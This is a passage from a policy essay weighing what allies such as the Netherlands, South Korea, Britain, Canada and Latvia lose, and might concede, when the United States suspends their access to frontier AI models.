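No allied government or regulator appears to have published an estimate of what its defenders lost. In June they complained mostly about dependence and what might happen next time, which makes sense after a 19-day suspension. Allies that had never had access could not identify a specific loss, but they had been without the head start since April. Winter-Levy and co-authors note that Anthropic had extended Mythos to only fifteen partner countries shortly before the order.

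### What different allies stand to lose

An ally that controls a bottleneck in the AI supply chain, such as the Netherlands or South Korea, can probably absorb the economic loss from a short delay. Its companies sell things that AI developers need, and those sales continue even if its ministries use an older model. The larger danger is that fast progress lets the United States replace the ally's supplies before the ally has got anything lasting in exchange for them.

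Washington is also likely to ask such an ally for the most. It can ask the Netherlands to give up sales to China, and it can ask Taiwan to build its newest factories in Arizona. These concessions cost billions and are hard to reverse, so the ally should compare them with what it would lose if it were refused access. If the alternative is a model three months behind, giving up a large export market for guaranteed access looks like a poor economic trade. It could still be worthwhile for defence, or if the ally expects Chokepoint World.

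Britain and Canada, which have privileged security ties with the United States, got early access to some models because Washington and American companies trusted their institutions. Without early access, they can lose months of preparation that most countries never had, and a government that has organised its cyber defence around it will feel the loss at once. The June order applied to Canada even though it belongs to the Five Eyes.

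The United States can ask these allies for restraint more than for money. It might want them to accept American security rules, limit their ties with China or let American agencies see a model first. Some concessions are hard to see because no agreement records them, as when a British government stays out of a coalition to protect its access. Whether such concessions are worthwhile depends on how regularly allies get access. Early access that Washington can cancel at short notice is still useful for finding flaws, but Britain should not concede as much for it as it would for permanent access.

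A country such as Latvia, which controls no supply bottleneck and has no special security role, may lose little in ordinary business. A Latvian company can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented chips and be about three months behind the frontier. Without a data centre, it could still use models small enough for consumer graphics chips, which Epoch AI found in August 2025 catch up with the frontier within a year. But if the advantage of frontier access grew, Latvia would have no supplies to trade for it and could only wait.

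Latvia is most exposed in security. It has the same kinds of banks and power grids to defend as larger allies, but fewer specialists and little chance of being the first ally to get access from the United States. Washington can ask it for policies such as stricter customs checks or a ban on Chinese equipment.

A request to stop using Chinese models would be more serious. By Raschka's count, moving from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would increase the lag from 93 days to 177. Latvia could keep running Ergo through a cutoff because Amazon has published the weights, but replacements would have to come from American companies or from weaker developers elsewhere. There could be good security reasons for such a ban in a ministry or a power company. A ban across the whole economy would remove much of Latvia's protection against a refusal, so Latvia should at least ask for early scans of its government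 networks in return.
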